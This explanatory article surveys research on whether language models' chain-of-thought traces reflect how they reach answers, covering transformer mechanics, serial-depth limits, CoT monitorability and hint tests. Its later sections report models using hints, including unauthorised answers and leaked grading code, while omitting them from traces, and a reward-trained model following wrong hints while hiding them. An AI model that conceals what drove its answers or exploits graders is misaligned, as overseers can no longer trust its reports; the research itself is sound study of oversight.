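# Whether a language model's answer comes from its written reasoning, from hidden computation or from memory, and how far its computation can be localised

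## Background: three ways a model can reach the same answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. It often writes out reasoning steps before it answers a question, and researchers call these steps a chain of thought (CoT) or a reasoning trace. The model may use the written steps to reach its answer, but it can also compute the answer internally without writing out the steps, or reproduce an answer from its training data. Even in the last two cases, the trace can look sensible, and people naturally read it as the reason for the answer. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Checking whether a trace is faithful takes experiments on the text and, often, on the inside of the network.

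### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rare word or a few digits. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Every layer has two parts, a set of attention heads that work in parallel and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A head lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, so in "47 × 6 =" the vector at the equals sign can take in information from both the 47 and the 6. The MLP handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and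 colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how these networks work internally, describes heads as mostly moving and combining information across positions, and MLPs as transforming it and often retrieving stored facts.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, if h₀ is the vector that enters the first layer, and a and m are what the heads and the MLP of each layer add, then after two layers

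h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

and so on up the stack. Because the total is a sum, researchers can ask how much any one head or MLP put into it.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. This single run from input to next token is called a forward pass. The software appends the new token to the input and runs the network again, repeating this until the text is finished.

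That loop matters because the number of layers is fixed, so one forward pass can carry out only so many steps in sequence. Inside the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. If the model computes the product 240 only near the top layer, the lower layers cannot use it unless the model writes "240" and the next pass takes it in at the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the written text at some point, which makes the trace a kind of working memory. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) cite theoretical results that a single pass cannot, in general, perform computations whose depth must grow with the length of the input. By contrast, according to the results they cite, an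 idealised transformer allowed to write t(n) intermediate tokens for an input of length n can simulate t(n) steps of any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

### Where traces come from

Early traces came from prompts that included an instruction such as "think step by step", which improved models' performance on many problems. Developers now train reasoning models to write long traces before answering. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a trace and an answer, and a reward for good answers adjusts the network. Korbak and colleagues point out that this treats the trace largely like the network's internal activity, because training shapes it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. A trace that helps produce a good answer can therefore be reinforced even if it describes the computation inaccurately.

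They also distinguish two reasons why a model might reason in writing. A hard enough task takes more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform, so the model has to write some of them out. The model may also write out reasoning it doesn't need for an easier task, in which case the answer may not have come from the written reasoning.

### One answer, three histories

Suppose someone asks a model for 47 × 6 and it writes "40 × 6 = 240, 7 × 6 = 42, total 282". This is a realistic answer. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) measured how much probability two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, assigned to short descriptions of three ways to multiply: splitting a number by place value, working in columns, and rounding then correcting. Both models assigned the most probability to splitting by place value, whether the problem was given as text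 or as an image, though the smaller model's margins over column work were thin. Balter and colleagues caution that this measures which descriptions the model is inclined to continue with, and doesn't directly show which algorithm it uses internally.

The model may have got 282 from its written reasoning. After it wrote 240 and then 42, attention heads would have retrieved those two numbers from their positions in the trace, and later layers would have added them. Even then, the trace would not explain everything, because forward passes also produce each written step. For example, the trace doesn't show how the model got 42 from 7 × 6.

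The model may instead have computed 282 directly from 47 and 6 in its layers, with the written steps making no difference. Networks do have mechanisms of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Features resembling a lookup table (add something near 36 to something near 60) worked alongside features that calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as in school, and didn't mention the lookup. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that a range of models have groups of MLP neurons that handle separate digit positions. A model might similarly compute 47 × 6 by combining an estimate of the product's size with the fact that 7 × 6 ends in 2.

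The remaining possibility is recall, in which the model reproduces "47 × 6 = 282" from its training data, perhaps from a multiplication table. Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation strictly, as near-exact retrieval of a token sequence from the training data, which typically works only if the wording has changed little. If the training data held a whole worked solution, the model may be recalling its written reasoning too. When the recalled item is a test question, researchers call this contamination, because a correct answer no longer measures what the test was designed to measure. In a milder form, the training data contains thousands of similar questions but not the question itself, and the model answers by following the familiar pattern. This falls somewhere between recall and computation, which no definition can separate sharply.

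The three histories leave identical text behind. They differ in what would have happened under other conditions:

| Change | If the model read the answer off the trace | If it computed the answer internally | If it recalled the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters "240" to "250" and the model writes the total | 292 | 282 | 282 |
| The model must answer at once, with no trace | A wrong answer or a lucky guess | 282 | 282 |
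| The question becomes 47 × 7, with a new trace allowed | 329, by way of 280 + 49 | 329, whatever the trace contains | A wrong answer, perhaps 282, unless the training data also held 47 × 7 |

Altering or removing the trace can show that the model depended on it, but neither test distinguishes internal computation from recall. Changing the question can, but this example is poorly suited to that test because there are only 810 products of a two-digit number and a single digit from 1 to 9, and a large training set could easily contain them all. A serious test of recall requires more possible problems than a model could store.

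The prediction of 292 can also fail for a model that does use its trace, because the model may catch the false step and correct it, sometimes without comment. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 but then adds the correct value, 13, to the other sides. An answer of 282 after an edit to 250 therefore shows that some computation outside the altered step supplied the correct value, but not that the model generally ignores its trace.

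### The causal picture

The three ways of reaching an answer can be drawn as arrows. When the model reads the answer off the trace, one arrow runs from the question to the trace and another from the trace to the answer. Internal computation is an arrow straight from the question to the answer. Recall is an arrow from the training data to the answer. The training data shape the whole network and so affect every route, but this arrow means specifically that training stored this particular answer. Because the question still has to trigger recall, an experimenter who varies only the question and the trace will see recall as a direct link from question to answer, just like internal computation.

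*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes four possible structures linking a model's instructions, its trace and its answer. In a causal chain, the instructions affect the answer only through the trace. In a common-cause structure, the instructions affect both the trace and the answer, but the trace does not affect the answer. In full connection, the instructions and the trace both affect the answer, and in isolation neither does.

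*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested for these structures by replacing a model's trace with a random one and, separately, by adding a wrong suggestion to the instructions ("I think the answer is" followed by a false value). With a random trace, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.816 to 0.040 on three-digit multiplication, but only from 0.998 to 0.994 on nine-digit addition. GPT-4 therefore depended on its trace for the multiplication and hardly at all for the addition, so we can't call a model's traces faithful or unfaithful in general.

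Fu and colleagues' interpretation of isolation as a sign that the model has memorised question-answer pairs is harder to accept, because internal computation could produce the same result. The test shows only that neither a scrambled trace nor a misleading hint changed the answer. In their own results, GPT-3.5-Turbo fell into the isolation class on nine-digit addition after seeing four or eight worked examples. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ordered pairs of nine-digit numbers, far more than any training set could list, so any correct answers there did not come from remembered sums.

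Blocking the answer's attention to the instructions does not fully remove the direct arrow. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a training method for more faithful traces, considers such a block, which leaves only the trace visible to the answer. Information about the instructions can still get through, because the network has already encoded it in the vectors at the trace's positions. In the example, the vector at "42" may also encode the original problem, 47 × 6, or even its result, 282. An answer can therefore depend on the activity at the trace's positions while depending little on the words written there.

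### When several routes run at once

A network can follow more than one of these histories to the same answer. Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that is set alight by a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Either one alone would have burned it down, although both played a part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to neural networks and argues that their redundancy is a main reason researchers can find incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

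In the 47 × 6 example, the model might both add up its written steps and compute 282 internally. If we remove only the written steps or block only the internal computation, the answer is still 282, so each test wrongly suggests that the disabled part doesn't contribute to the answer. Only disabling both at once would show that the answer needs at least one of them.

The 250 test can't show which route produced the original answer either, because the routes didn't conflict in that run. The test makes them give different answers, 292 from the trace and 282 from inside the model, so the result shows only which route prevails when they conflict.

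*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes steps from a trace and checks whether the answer changes, but acknowledges that redundant reasoning limits this test. If a model maintains k independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them. A model that reasons through several routes will therefore look as if its steps don't contribute to the answer. An edit that changes the answer is good evidence that the step can matter, but an unchanged answer is weak evidence for any conclusion.

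The mixture also seems to vary from one question to the next. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) estimated how much a trace influences the answer, and found that on grade-school word problems the influence tended to be larger when the problem needed a longer calculation. It was close to zero almost throughout on questions about popular misconceptions. This fits the idea that models rely on written reasoning when a forward pass is too short for the computation. If so, the trace is least likely to fully explain the answer on easy questions such as 47 × 6.

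### Looking inside the network

If the text cannot settle the matter, the network's activity might. Four terms recur in work of this kind.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, such as particular attention heads and MLPs, and the connections between them, that is said to carry out a given behaviour. Researchers judge a proposed circuit by how much of the behaviour it reproduces on its own and how much the rest of the network still produces without it.

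Ablation means replacing the activity of one part of a model with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and seeing what changes. If the model can then no longer multiply, that part was necessary for multiplying, at least under those conditions.

Activation patching copies the activity of one part of the model from one run into another. If copying one attention head's activity from a run on 47 × 7 into a run on 47 × 6 changes the answer from 282 to 329, that head carries information that determines the answer.

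A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activity. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) used one to test how well the correct digit of an answer could be read from the residual stream at layers 3, 6, 9 and 12.

Researchers localise a computation in the hope that different routes to an answer leave different evidence inside the model. If a probe finds 282 in the residual stream before the model has written any steps, the answer was available early, and patching can test whether the model went on to use it. If the total changes when an experimenter overwrites the activations at the position of "240", the answer depended at least partly on the written reasoning. And if recall and calculation relied on separate parts of the model, ablating the parts used for recall would damage remembered answers and spare newly calculated ones.

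These methods also have weaknesses. A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe trained on a language model with entirely random weights still did better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Ablation suffers from overdetermination as much as edits to the trace do, because other parts of the network can take over from the one removed. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, whereas even the short trace for 47 × 6 takes many forward passes.

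Recall and calculation may not be cleanly separated inside the network either. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) identified the components of a model's weights most involved in memorisation and removed them. The edited model could still do general logical reasoning and answer factual questions when given text containing the answer, but it got worse at retrieving facts from memory and at arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on narrow, specialised directions in the weights whether or not the model has memorised the particular sum. This makes it quite plausible that a model answers 47 × 6 by remembering that 7 × 6 is 42 and calculating the rest.

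## The view that the written reasoning does the work

On this view, a model that solves a hard problem using written reasoning does so because of that reasoning. Supporters accept that some traces are unfaithful, but they argue that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough calculation has to continue in the trace.

### What one forward pass cannot compute

One example task is to work out which of five cards in a row ends up first after a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges the row. Mathematicians call each rearrangement a permutation, and applying them one after another is called composing them. The obvious method is to keep track of the current order and update it once per instruction, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the list.

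Theorists study such tasks with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. These are different from the circuits that researchers look for inside language models. A Boolean circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same depth can work simultaneously, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

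Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a transformer answering without written reasoning can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by constant-depth circuits whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length, including gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The proofs allow the model's numerical precision to grow slowly with the length of the input. With fixed precision the limit is tighter, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. On long enough inputs, a fixed-precision model answering without written reasoning can't tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Both limits hold for any setting of the network's weights, so training can't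 remove them.

The card task is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations in one pass. Feng and colleagues applied similar reasoning to ordinary mathematics in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), they concluded that a fixed-depth transformer can solve certain problems, such as linear equations, only with a trace.

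These theorems show that the model fails at some length, but not that it fails at a length that matters in practice. A network doesn't have to go through the card instructions in order. It can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million. A model with dozens of layers might therefore manage any list someone would realistically give it, if it learned this method in training.

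Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that models often don't learn such methods in training. The team trained small transformers from scratch on freshly generated problems. Models that wrote no trace mostly stayed around 20% accuracy on permutations of five objects, the same as guessing. Models that wrote out the running result after each instruction did well on the task.

Li and colleagues tested whether written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from in training. They trained the models that wrote no trace to predict the same partial results, but didn't let them write the results down and read them back. The models with a trace still did better, by a wide margin when the network had few layers. The same happened when models evaluated random logic circuits or repeatedly squared a number and took the remainder. A single layer was enough for these tasks if the model could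 write. Shallow models without a trace coped with moderately long inputs when adding numbers modulo 7, which a network can do largely in parallel.

### What written steps add

Li and colleagues also proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can reproduce any Boolean circuit with T gates. In their construction, each written token is the output of one gate. The vector that marks the current position in the text also encodes which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches those input values from the question or from earlier in the trace, and the MLP computes the gate's output. Once written, that output is available to the model's first layer at the next step, so the calculation can go on for as long as the text does.

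How much this helps depends on how the length of the trace grows with the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out several cases:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory |
| About n | Every task for a machine with a fixed number of internal states, including the card task |
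| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which logarithmically many steps help. One reason, from Li and colleagues' proof, is that a trace that short has only polynomially many possible versions, so a shallow circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one. A trace therefore has to be fairly long to be necessary in principle.

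The positive results are weaker evidence about real models than the negative ones because they show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume a slightly unusual transformer in their constructions, and note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model may require too much compute to be practical. The overall conclusions still hold, though. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, places essentially all known results for transformers without a trace inside TC⁰, and covers work on the minimum number of written steps that particular problems require.

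On this view, the content of the tokens matters as well as their number. Li and colleagues use it to explain an experiment by Wei and colleagues (2022), in which a model wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning and did no better than when it answered directly. They argue that the dots gave the model extra passes but stored no intermediate results.

### The trace as working memory

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations turned this theory into a claim about current models, which they call the externalized reasoning property. They say that transformers must use the trace as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that by default people can understand what it contains.

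The architecture supports only the claim about working memory. The theorems don't rule out a model using English words as a private code, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the text to be readable because models first learn to predict human writing and tend to keep using words as people do. That expectation is reasonable, but it depends on how developers train models, and further training could weaken it.

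"Sufficiently difficult" also needs to be quantified, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate point, such as a written token.

They calculate the depth by breaking the network down into operations on at most two numbers and counting the steps on the longest path. A multiplication takes one step, and so does applying a neuron's nonlinear function. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results; adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Their toy example has one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. The first layer takes two steps (multiply, apply the function), the second takes four (multiply,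 add in two steps, apply the function) and the output takes three (multiply, add in two steps), for a depth of 9. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, they get a depth of 4,490 at the maximum text length. This is an upper bound, since a different arrangement might compute the same thing in fewer steps.

The result depends on which points count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a rule that anyone can apply before training starts. The model's outputs at that point must have begun as imitations of text or other material that people understand. They must still consist only of tokens that got their meaning that way, and developers must not have changed the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. Training also must not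 adjust the tokens as if they were continuous internal values. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, the depth is then roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 that Sheffield and colleagues get by going through the model part by part. It is less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same network, mainly because Sheffield and colleagues let one step be any function of two 32-bit values. The absolute number therefore means little, but comparisons between models under one rule can be informative.

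If Gemma 3 1B writes 1,000 tokens, the whole run can contain a chain of nearly two million steps, but any stretch longer than about 1,950 steps must pass through the text. These figures quantify the working-memory argument. However, 1,950 steps also allow a lot of computation between two tokens, and a step such as 7 × 6 = 42 probably needs far fewer operations in a row.

Depth measures only the length of a chain of steps, and a long chain need not involve sophisticated computation. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because each of its layers runs two long normalisation routines on just 16 numbers, which together add 12,200 steps. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure.

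### Traces the model needs and traces it doesn't

The serial-depth argument may reconcile this view with well-known cases of unfaithful traces. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguished tasks for which a model needs its trace from tasks for which it doesn't. As Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Emmons and colleagues argued that earlier demonstrations of misleading traces came from the second kind, where the model could work out the answer internally and write a justification afterwards (post-hoc reasoning).

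For hard tasks, Emmons and colleagues chose ones that a model could do well only with a written trace. They then looked for instructions that would let the model succeed while keeping the relevant reasoning out of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the models struggled to do this. That is good evidence that the models depended on the written reasoning, because a model that could reach the answer another way could have left the reasoning out and still succeeded.

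METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar result in August 2025 by hiding clues in questions that models could not feasibly answer otherwise. In the usual tests of this kind, the clue gives the answer away, so a model can use it without writing anything. METR also used clues that took some working out. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) found that when a model needed its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this. How informative a trace is seems to depend heavily on how much the model needs it, so results from easy clues may not carry over to hard ones.

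Even if a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, it may have recalled a whole worked solution instead of working the problem out as it wrote.

### How far the argument reaches

The serial-depth argument covers only tasks too long for one pass. The theorems don't determine which tasks those are for any particular model, so researchers have to find out by testing what the model can do without writing.

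Even a necessary trace can leave out part of the reason for an answer. Bürger and colleagues counted a trace as necessary if the model, when it had to answer at once, gave the target answer with a probability below 1%. In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and compared how often the model was right with and without it. If the model is right 50% of the time with a fact and 40% without it, they reason, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" at least 24%. The reasoning in the traces almost never used either fact.

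Those influences might have bypassed the trace. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces that the model had written without the fact and cut them off where its answer had settled. They then added the fact to the question, kept the trace and its activations unchanged, and made the model answer immediately, which is called forced answering. The answer shifted by only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore passed through the trace. The fact changed what the model wrote before giving its diagnosis, although the model didn't present it there as a reason.

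This suggests that a trace can be necessary without being a complete explanation. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a trace will reliably reveal a factor only if handling that factor itself takes many forward passes in a row, as it very likely did in Emmons and colleagues' tasks. A patient's sex, by contrast, can slightly influence many steps without needing a step of its own. The largest model they tested has 31 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in frontier models.

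Sheffield and colleagues' measure counts a trace as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, so it does not address this problem. They designed it this way because nobody can know before training how legible a trace will be.

The argument also weakens as models do more computation per token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the depth of ordinary transformers will grow slowly, by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Changes to the architecture can increase depth much faster. A looped transformer, which runs through its layers k times before each token, multiplies depth by k. A model that feeds its activations back into itself for 1,000 steps without writing a token multiplies it by 1,000.

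OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4. Astra's traces are substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors' traces. The cause is unclear, but greater depth may be part of it.

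## The view that the answer is often reached without the written reasoning

Most questions that people ask a language model need no more calculation than one forward pass can do. On this view, the model often reaches the answer to such questions inside the network, then writes reasoning that justifies the answer but didn't produce it. Supporters can accept that some hard tasks require written reasoning, but they argue that sensible-looking reasoning doesn't show whether the task required it. They also argue that the reasons models give often leave out what influenced the answer.

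A trace may omit something that influenced the answer, or the answer may not depend on the trace at all. The evidence bears on both claims, which are easy to confuse. The thyroid diagnoses showed that a trace can omit an influence even when the answer depends on the trace, so evidence of an omission does not by itself show that the answer did not depend on the trace.

### Why a model might justify its answer afterwards

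A model has little need for its written reasoning, or trace, when a question is easy. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, mostly defends reading traces, but accepts that the trace and the answer to an easy question may be two separate reports of what the network worked out in one pass. The trace could still be accurate, since it might describe the internal reasoning that produced the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that a model already confident in its answer gains little by deriving it again, so with limited compute it makes sense to write reasons for the answer it has.

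Ignoring the trace can also be the right thing to do. In nostalgebraist's example, someone is asked which language is most common in Paris, and then something takes over their voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. When they regain control for the last word, they should say "French". Similarly, if an experimenter plants a false step in a model's trace, a good model should ignore it, but the experiment will then count the model as unfaithful. This may help explain the finding in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) that larger models depended less on their traces, since more questions are easy for a larger model. Reliance on the trace also varied greatly from task to task.

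Models also learn from text in which people argue for conclusions they have already reached. Replying to a comment on the essay, nostalgebraist describes someone in an internet dispute who wants to avoid looking foolish, tries out several arguments privately and posts the one that works best. The post doesn't mention this motive, so a model trained to continue such text would learn to write persuasive reasons and leave out what prompted them.

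Reinforcement learning does little to correct this. The usual training on problems with checkable answers doesn't reward correct intermediate steps or a full statement of the reasoning, as Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues point out in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that sentences in a trace generally serve some function, and that mentioning a particular influence may not help the model. For example, if a user suggests option B, the suggestion can make arguments for B seem stronger without there being any benefit to the model in mentioning it.

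These are reasons to expect post-hoc reasoning, but they don't tell us how common it is.

### How the hint test works

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's answer, so in a hint test they add a cause of their own. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
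3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the option in the cue.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the cue. Stricter scorers also require the trace to rely on the cue, since a model might mention it only in passing.

The result is a fraction:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the cue ÷ all switched answers

If 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the one the cue suggests, and the traces for 50 of those acknowledge the cue, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The other 800 cases are excluded because nothing shows that the cue affected them. Some of the 200 may have switched by chance, since any change to a prompt can change the answer of a model that was nearly undecided.

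Turpin and colleagues popularised this approach in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks when this pattern pointed to wrong answers, yet the pattern never appeared in the written reasoning.

The traces did change, however, as a reader called Reed pointed out in a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, which had first described them as roughly constant. In Reed's example, a model had to judge whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a sensible sentence about soccer, and the prompt suggested that it wasn't. The model then wrote that the phrase was uncommon in soccer. The hint test can't show whether the model settled on the suggested answer and invented a reason for it, or whether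 the suggestion led it to write a bad argument, which then led it to the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used six types of hint, including a user's or expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. They reported that Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and R1 39%. For hints such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

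The unfaithful traces were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models also acknowledged the hints less often on harder questions. This is compatible with the idea that models need their traces for hard tasks, because the hints gave the answer away however hard the question was, and Anthropic concedes that none of the tasks was hard enough to require a trace.

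Chen and colleagues also trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by rewarding correct answers to difficult maths and coding problems. They expected this to make the model rely more on its written reasoning and so mention hints more often. The rate at which it mentioned them rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

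In another experiment, researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time. For example, when asked which of four things increases cancer risk, a model might argue at length for fish because the hint pointed to it. In some traces, it reasoned towards the correct option and then abruptly switched to the hinted one without giving a reason. These switches are better evidence that the model didn't use its written reasoning than the failures to mention the hint, because the written argument supported a different answer.

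### Hint tests on newer models

Other tests have found much higher rates of acknowledgement, even for the same model. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reported a rate of 74.8% for R1.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size.

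Young gives three likely reasons for the gap between 39% and 74.8% for R1. The provider may have updated the model, the new scorer counted more things as acknowledgement, and the new hints were more explicit. For example, Young's "unauthorised access" hint told the model to use the answer, while Anthropic's version let the model decide.

The scoring method alone can change the result a great deal. Young scored the same traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer depended on the hint. The other first searched for telltale words, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any match as acknowledgement. Three other language models then voted on the traces without a match.

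| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate under one method and the second lowest under the other. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that faithfulness rates are not objective properties of a model. That seems right for the exact percentages, which makes comparisons between studies unreliable. The basic finding still holds, because under both methods every model omitted some of the hints that had changed its answer.

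Tests that use only wrong hints may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's other reasoning, which may make the model more likely to discuss the hint.

Final responses mention the hint even less often than the reasoning traces do. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, although a short response will leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

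*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* extends the test to newer commercial models. With simple cues, Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often, but GPT-5.5 was the most likely to conceal the ones it followed. The GPT-5.5 result needs some caution because OpenAI has usually not shown its commercial models' raw traces, and a hint missing from a summary might still be in the full trace.

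### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

One objection to hint tests is that they are contrived, because people don't normally slip answers into a question's metadata. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", about properties such as films' release dates. They chose items with different values, so answering yes to both or no to both was a contradiction.

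They asked each question ten times and used three conditions to separate a consistent bias from random error. The model's accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no. The question it got wrong more often had to be one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini met these conditions in 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 7.42%. The rates were much lower for the strongest models of the time: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. These figures aren't comparable with those from hint tests, which count only answers that a cue has changed. This study counts all pairs, including the many that were easy for the model.

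In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, with the explanation that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, with the explanation that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

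Arcuschin and colleagues think the models usually lean towards an answer first and then argue for it, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that different wording might instead lead a model to recall different facts, and so to reach different answers.

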